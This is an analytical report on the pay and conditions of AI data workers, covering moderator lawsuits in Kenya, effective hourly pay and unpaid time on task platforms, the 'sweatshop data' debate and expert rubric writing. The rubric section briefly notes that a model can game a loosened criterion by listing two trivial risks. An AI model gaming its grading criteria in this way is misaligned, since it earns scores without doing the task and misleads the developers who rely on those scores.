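Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a case that other former workers brought against Meta and Sama over their treatment, seeking an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings each. Meta had argued in earlier litigation that moderators couldn't sue it in Kenya because it was not registered there. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. It let the claims proceed but did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything.

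Legislation may have made later claims harder. Kinyua says that under the Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024, workers can sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company that hired it. She is a campaigner, and courts may interpret the law differently. If she is right, workers with a claim would depend on the outsourcing firm having enough money to pay.

In November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits, though it had also lost the Meta contract that spring. A worker who wins a case against Sama may now have to compete with its other creditors for the money.

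The larger question of whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed was still open that month, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026). The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The litigation had made the moderators' injuries widely known but had not yet settled who should pay for them.

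### Why workers stay, and how some refuse

Workers who know they are underpaid don't necessarily leave. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes what researchers call a "regime of entrapment". Recruiters promise young Kenyans a route into the technology industry, but the workers then find it hard to get out. Firms may place them "on the bench", suspending them without pay but expecting them to stay available. One former moderator, Lilian, spent months at a time on the bench and struggled to pay for rent and food.

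Experience in data work doesn't help much with finding another job. Many workers leave after years without a recognised certificate, and some have signed contracts that forbid them to work for competitors. One accounting graduate had been in data work for eight years. Another worker kept several CVs for different online tasks but felt he had "no CV" to show an ordinary employer.

AlgorithmWatch doesn't name the researchers behind the idea of entrapment, and it combines the idea with testimonies from its own survey, which it circulated in Telegram and WhatsApp groups. The article is therefore better evidence of how workers can become stuck than of how many do. It does suggest that recognition could have economic value if it took the form of a certificate in data work that employers outside the industry accepted. An annotator with that certificate could threaten to leave and might get better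 terms. Public gratitude wouldn't give her that option, and a certificate wouldn't either if her town had no other jobs.

Workers can also refuse a particular task without leaving. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) describes two garment factories near Delhi that asked tailors to wear head-mounted cameras. The company behind the cameras wanted footage of skilled hands for AI, and offered factories free reports on worker productivity in return. Supervisors gave the tailors other explanations. At one factory, Ankush Yadav and his friends opened the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found that the devices were recording their hands and voices.

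Workers began taking the cameras off, or putting them on and off so often that the footage became useless. After two weeks, both factories dropped the trial. Nobody explained why, and the cameras were also causing headaches, so refusal may not have been the only reason. Still, the tailors regained some control over their work because they understood what the employer wanted from it, and they didn't first need recognition from anyone outside the factory.

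The India Forum reports that the workers received a carton of mango drink for wearing the cameras. Their pay later rose for a different reason. During a wave of strikes in the area that spring, the state government announced a 35% increase in the minimum wage, and workers at the larger factory stopped work until managers agreed to apply it. One tailor's monthly salary rose from 15,108 to 18,500 rupees.

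## How much work goes unpaid and whether expert data work differs

A pay rise is worth less to someone whose job includes hours that nobody pays for. Effective hourly pay shows how much less. To calculate it, divide a worker's earnings by all the hours the job takes:

effective hourly pay = earnings ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour for 20 hours and spends another 10 unpaid hours searching for tasks and taking tests. She receives $300 for 30 hours' work, or $10 an hour. If a nurse earns $50 in eight hours and then spends a ninth hour entering data without pay, the nurse's hourly pay falls from $6.25 to $5.56.

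Researchers report unpaid time either as a share of total time or relative to paid time, and the two are easy to confuse. The annotator's 10 unpaid hours are a third of her total time but equal to half her paid time. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on crowdsourced annotation, cites an earlier finding that workers on task platforms spend 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, which is equal to 30% of their paid time but is 23% of their total time.

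It is hard to decide which minutes count as unpaid work. Workers receive no separate pay for reading a task's instructions, but the price of the task may be meant to cover that time. Someone who checks for new tasks while cooking dinner is only partly waiting for work. Two careful researchers could therefore reach different figures for the same worker.

### What software recorded on Mechanical Turk

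Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, made the most detailed measurement of unpaid work. They built a browser extension that recorded when workers were active on a task and when they were on other parts of Mechanical Turk, such as the search page or the form for messaging requesters. For a week, 100 workers used it while completing 40,903 tasks. The median worker spent 1 hour 7 minutes a day on tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activities, or 33% of the total. Median pay was $3.76 an hour counting only time on tasks, and $2.83 including the unpaid time.

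If a third of one worker's time were unpaid, a wage of $3.76 would fall to about $2.50. The median wage fell by only 25% because the worker with the median wage isn't necessarily the one with the median share of unpaid time.

Workers lost the most to a single activity when they worked on a task until its time limit ran out, which earns nothing. This happened to 37% of them, including some who had accepted many tasks at once to stop others from taking them and then couldn't finish in time. 92% of workers started tasks and then gave them back, often a sign that the description had been misleading. Checking on payments had the highest median time, at 13 minutes a day including the expired tasks. The mean time spent looking out for work was twice the mean for payments, because a few workers spent hours watching the pages of their favourite requesters.

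Experienced workers lost less time to unpaid work. Those who did tasks reserved for Amazon's "Masters" spent about 20% of their time on it, compared with 43% for the rest, though only 21 workers in the sample did such tasks.

This is good evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Toxtli and colleagues also chose to undercount. They treated reading instructions and taking breaks as neither paid nor unpaid, the extension didn't track the outside forums where workers look for advice, and their list of unpaid activities doesn't include tasks that a requester rejects. But they counted every look at the earnings page as labour, which is debatable.

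The sample is the main weakness. The participants were volunteers, some from the researchers' own mailing lists, and 86 of the 100 lived in the United States or India. Participants could also see daily charts of their unpaid time, which may have changed how they worked.

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used data from 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks to estimate a median wage of about $2 an hour. The estimate depends on how they treat time spent searching for tasks, rejected tasks and tasks that workers never submit. They also found that the average requester paid more than $11 an hour. A typical worker earned much less because low-paying requesters posted far more of the work, so averaging pay across requesters can overstate what workers earn.

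### Outlier, Egypt and Latin America

Mechanical Turk has become less important since chatbots became a mass product, and the evidence on newer work is weaker. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with contractors who train language models for Outlier and its competitors. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of two task platforms. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) questioned annotators in Latin America, focusing on women.

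| Source | Sample | Record of time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | More than 50 interviews | Workers' own estimates | Outlier pay, including unpaid work, of about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany |
| Raymond and colleagues | 639 complete questionnaires, 2024 | Workers' own reports, without separating paid and unpaid time | $1.22 an hour; $58.76 a month |
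| Mushro | 30 annotators, May to August 2025 | None | Half received payment only sometimes or infrequently |

The clearest case in AlgorithmWatch's investigation is John, who took a job with Outlier in Brighton before starting a doctorate in literature. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training. The unpaid training reduced his effective pay to $11.25 an hour, below the British minimum wage, which his official rate only just exceeded.

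The figures for Portugal, the United States and Germany are rougher, because each is one worker's estimate. If the American worker's nominal rate was also $15 an hour, an effective rate below $5 would mean that more than two-thirds of their total time was unpaid, compared with the third that Toxtli and colleagues recorded. Overestimation could explain some of the gap, since most of the Mechanical Turk workers overestimated their unpaid time, but their median error was only 14%.

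Outlier's rules offer another explanation. A timer runs during each task, and when it reaches the limit, the contractor can give up or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, a contractor who still hasn't finished after the extra time earns nothing, so one expired task can leave several hours of work unpaid. Contractors in several countries independently described these rules to AlgorithmWatch, which is good evidence that the rules exist, but the interviews can't show what the average Outlier contractor earns. Outlier did not answer the reporters' specific questions.

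AlgorithmWatch also quotes a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. That is 34%, very close to what Toxtli and colleagues found with a different method. A third is therefore a reasonable estimate for task platforms before the chatbot boom. It doesn't apply to offices, where annotators don't have to search for tasks and the unpaid hours come from rechecks and overtime.

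The Egyptian survey has the largest sample of the three, and Raymond and colleagues describe their method fully. They recruited people through paid tasks on Microworkers and Clickworker, so they reached active users but not those who had given up. The survey is less useful for measuring unpaid work because it asked about time "on platforms", which could include searching for tasks. If respondents included their searches, $1.22 is already their effective pay. If they counted only tasks, and a third of their time was unpaid, the true figure is about $0.81. More women than men checked for new work more than once a day (51% compared with 38%).

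The monthly average also makes typical earnings look higher than they were. Nearly half of those who gave a figure had earned less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4% had earned more than $300. Some of the money then went on fees for receiving payment, which a full calculation of effective pay would subtract. To bring their earnings home, 120 people used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates. Payment could also be slow, and one respondent described a transfer that spent 39 days at Clickworker before moving to PayPal.

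Mushro's survey can't measure unpaid hours. It used snowball sampling, in which participants pass the questionnaire on to people they know, and drew on groups interested in discussing working conditions. Some of its percentages don't fit a sample of 30. For example, 68.8% of respondents were women, which matches 11 people out of 16 but no whole number out of 30, so some questions may have had far fewer answers. Mushro is also affiliated with Sapien AI, a company that uses annotators. The finding that half the respondents were paid irregularly is a reason to run a larger study, but not an estimate for the region.

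Mushro describes a kind of unpaid time that the other studies measure badly. María, a mother of two in Caracas, starts looking for tasks on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, at 4 a.m. If she logs on 15 minutes late, the tasks may all be gone. She then checks the screen repeatedly while looking after her child and her mother. A browser extension would record a few seconds for each check, even though the job determines when she gets up.

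### The dispute over "sweatshop data"

*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, July 2025) argued that AI was outgrowing "sweatshop data", the simple, monotonous labelling that companies bought in bulk from people earning a few dollars an hour. Such labelling had been enough to produce friendly chatbots and speech recognition. But by then models had learned the basics and struggled with long projects, such as running a large software system without failures or security holes.

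Besiroglu and colleagues concluded that developers needed to buy reinforcement learning environments instead of fixed datasets. These environments are pieces of software where a model attempts a task, receives a score and learns from it. Building one that teaches an entire job takes months of concentrated work by someone who knows the job well. They therefore expected full-time specialists to replace both cheap contractors and experts who work only a few hours.

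All three have an interest in the answer, since they work at Mechanize, a start-up that builds such environments, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Mechanize describes its typical product as a take-home test for a coding agent, with instructions, time to work and a way to score the result.

In *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, published in TIME, Perrigo (2025) agreed with the claim about where the big money was going but disputed the claim about the low-paid workforce. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Perrigo that the number of low-paid workers was growing. Many were now checking whether finished models worked as intended, and Miceli said these were the same people who had earlier labelled data or moderated content. Meta and TikTok also still relied on thousands of contractors to remove harmful posts.

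The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Besiroglu and colleagues describe what the best models need to improve, whereas Miceli describes who has a job. A shop that wants a model to recognise its products still needs labelled pictures of them, however well a frontier model writes software. Spending on experts can therefore grow faster than spending on simple labels while both workforces expand. Neither side gives a count of workers, so Miceli's observation rests on her contact with them.

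Later evidence supports the claim that expert work is growing. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The evidence on low-paid work is mixed. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) reports interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia, all of whom said they were getting less work as AI advanced and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. But ten people are too few to show an industry-wide decline, and China's government is extending its labelling pilots to more cities. Sama's liquidation, reported by Perrigo, doesn't establish a decline either, because the lawsuits and the loss of its Meta contract may have contributed.

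The essay's title is therefore an overstatement, although simple labelling has probably become less important to the leading AI companies. Perrigo's summary of the argument also assumes that people with doctorates won't accept poverty wages. This is doubtful, because a qualification raises pay only if its holder can get a better offer elsewhere. Three in five of the Egyptian respondents had a science or technical degree. *The human cogs in the AI machine*, Rani and Williams's survey of data workers in Kenya and India for the International Labour Organization, found poor pay and well-being whether or not the workers had advanced degrees.

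### What specialists earn

Some specialists can earn high hourly rates for data work. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour that October. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, found platforms offering professionals $100 an hour or more. Mercor, one of the best-known platforms, recruits professionals for AI developers. Its chief executive said in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that it has paid poets $150 an hour. A Mercor advertisement on AITraining.jobs, *Geophysics Expert*, offers $80 to $90 an hour to design and review tests of how well AI interprets mineral exploration data.

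These are advertised rates for particular jobs and, like the requesters' average on Mechanical Turk, they don't show how many hours of work are available at that pay. Yang found that specialists in rich countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but that such tasks were rare and hard to get. Most of Yang's interviewees did general labelling, normally for A$6 a day or less.

High rates protect specialists from the worst effects of unpaid time. Suppose a lawyer spends five unpaid hours on tests and then gets five hours of work at $400 an hour. Her effective pay is $200 an hour. An annotator paid $15 an hour would, with the same hours, earn an effective $7.50, which is close to or below minimum wage.

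The lawyer's hourly pay is a poor guide to whether she can rely on the income. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer it calls Katya. After AI had automated much of her work in content marketing, she answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. It led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer called Melvin asked about her CV. Before she could start, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software.

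Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and criteria for judging other answers. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. The project stopped two days later, and after a few more days a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Two eight-hour days at $45 an hour would bring in only $720, and Katya had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. She took the job and worked until she had to sleep.

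Larger projects have ended as abruptly. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation, describes a Mercor project for Meta called Musen. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, and several said Mercor had recently told them it would run until the end of the year. Mercor then closed it, citing changes to the project's scope, and offered them similar work for less money. A spokesperson called the information inaccurate but wouldn't say which part. Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, treats the closure as a way to cut pay. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but Meta may also have changed what it wanted.

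Many of the people who accept such terms have lost other work. Futurism quotes Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who was laid off in 2024 and now critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. He reasons that AI would continue whether or not he took part. Besiroglu and colleagues correctly predicted the demand for expertise, but they did not allow for experts with as little bargaining power as these contractors have. AI companies can buy much of the expertise they need from temporary contractors through Mercor.

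### 5,770 advertisements and an empty screen

A specialist's longest stretch of unpaid time can come before they have earned anything. For the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), reporters collected job advertisements from Mindrift, a platform that recruits "AI tutors", between 16 March and 19 July 2025. They found more than 5,770 postings in 62 countries but only 238 different job titles, an average of about 24 postings per title. Some postings with different titles had identical descriptions. The number of postings reflects how widely Mindrift advertised, so it can't be used to count vacancies.

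Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, so workers earn nothing while they wait for one. Tasneem, a worker in South Africa, spent much of her day refreshing her screen. When a project called Elephant came up, workers had to post elephant emojis to show interest, and those who were slow missed out. In July the company celebrated reaching 10,000 members on its chat server. Tasneem took this as bad news because she didn't think there was enough work for so many people.

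Blessing, a worker in Nigeria, spent nearly three months on tests and waited another month for her first task. Even at an hour a week, the tests would have taken around 12 unpaid hours, which her first earnings would have had to make up for. After six months, Mindrift blocked her account, which still held about $140, for breaking a rule it never identified.

Mindrift told the reporters that task numbers fluctuate and that it needs a large pool because contributors typically work only a few hours a week. It also advertises to clients that it can supply, for example, 50 cybersecurity experts it has already vetted. Some researchers suspect that platforms collect workers to impress investors and win contracts, which the reporters call "labour hedging". Antonio Casilli points out that investors use LinkedIn too. The postings are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the platform gets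 a reserve of qualified people, who bear the burden of staying available.

A survey of working annotators would miss many of the people who worked unpaid and then left. Ephantus Kanyugi, who trained recruits for other platforms in Kenya, recalled that most received nothing for their first month's work and that perhaps 10 out of 100 stayed. A survey of those who stayed would exclude the other 90, who may have earned nothing. Kanyugi's figures are one man's recollection, but the same problem affects any study that recruits through paid tasks, including Toxtli and colleagues' and the Egyptian survey.

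A platform can reduce the time workers spend waiting for jobs. Prolific, a smaller competitor of Mechanical Turk, limits the number of workers to match the available jobs, gives more opportunities to those who have done fewer tasks, and requires clients to pay at least $8 an hour. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI's Somewhat Hidden Secret* describes a survey of 934 Mechanical Turk workers. The 165 who also used Prolific rated it significantly fairer than any other platform. Respondents who spent more than 30% of their time looking for work felt much more unfairly treated than the others. The researchers did not seek a representative sample, and other differences between the platforms may also explain the ratings.

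Mindrift says on its website that it bases pay rates on local living costs, as well as on expertise and language skills, so a physicist in Johannesburg may earn less than one in Boston for grading the same answer. Kinyua, of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said that someone with a doctorate who does annotation gets "paid like everybody else".

### Lawyers and scientists who write grading criteria

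Much of the new expert work is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a model's answers. Models could learn to code by trial and error because software can check a program by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers therefore pay professionals to list what a good one contains, then train the model to score well against that list.

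Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's concept of surplus labour partly fits a lawyer who writes a rubric for a model's advice on ending a lease. She is a field expert, her knowledge goes into the model, and any unpaid tests or training should be counted as part of the labour that produced it. She may not know whose model it is, just as Mercor's managers told Katya only that she was working for "the client". She also can't decide whether the model should give legal advice.

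In other ways she is unlike the nurse who enters data in an unpaid ninth hour. She has agreed to a separate job and is well paid for it, at $400 an hour. The developer is paying for her judgement, which is what the developers in the 2022 study largely ignored in their experts. "Deskilling", in the sense of ignoring what an expert knows, therefore describes rubric writing poorly.

The developer pays the lawyer once for her rubric but can use it to train many versions of a model. A lawyer who drafts a standard contract for a company also gets one fee however often the company uses it, but the contract rarely leaves its author with fewer clients. If the model replaces some of the rubric author's future work, her fee may not cover what she has lost. In Marx's sense, she can perform surplus labour even at $400 an hour if the company that hires her profits from her work.

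The idea of precision labour fits only part of the lawyer's work. Her first criterion might require the answer to state the correct notice period, which leaves little room for argument. Her second might require it to warn the tenant adequately, and two good lawyers could disagree about whether it does. If a reviewer returns the rubric because graders give different scores, she may replace the second criterion with "mentions at least two risks". Graders will then agree more often, but a model can earn the points by listing two trivial risks. Revising the rubric this way produces performative accuracy, much as labelling a voice clip to suit the checker does.

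But the lawyer was hired to remove some ambiguity, and that work is neither hidden nor excessive if the client pays for it and training the model requires it. She also sets the standard herself, while the annotators in Chinese centres had to guess somebody else's. Her work becomes precision labour when a reviewer demands changes that don't improve the rubric, especially if she isn't paid to make them. Nobody has yet published fieldwork on these platforms comparable to Zhang's nine months, so it is unclear how often this happens.

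Some highly qualified people also do unpaid work. An American teacher with a doctorate told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document for Outlier. The system then flagged two problems to correct before the timer ran out. The teacher fixed one but couldn't work out what the other was, and risked getting no pay for the task.
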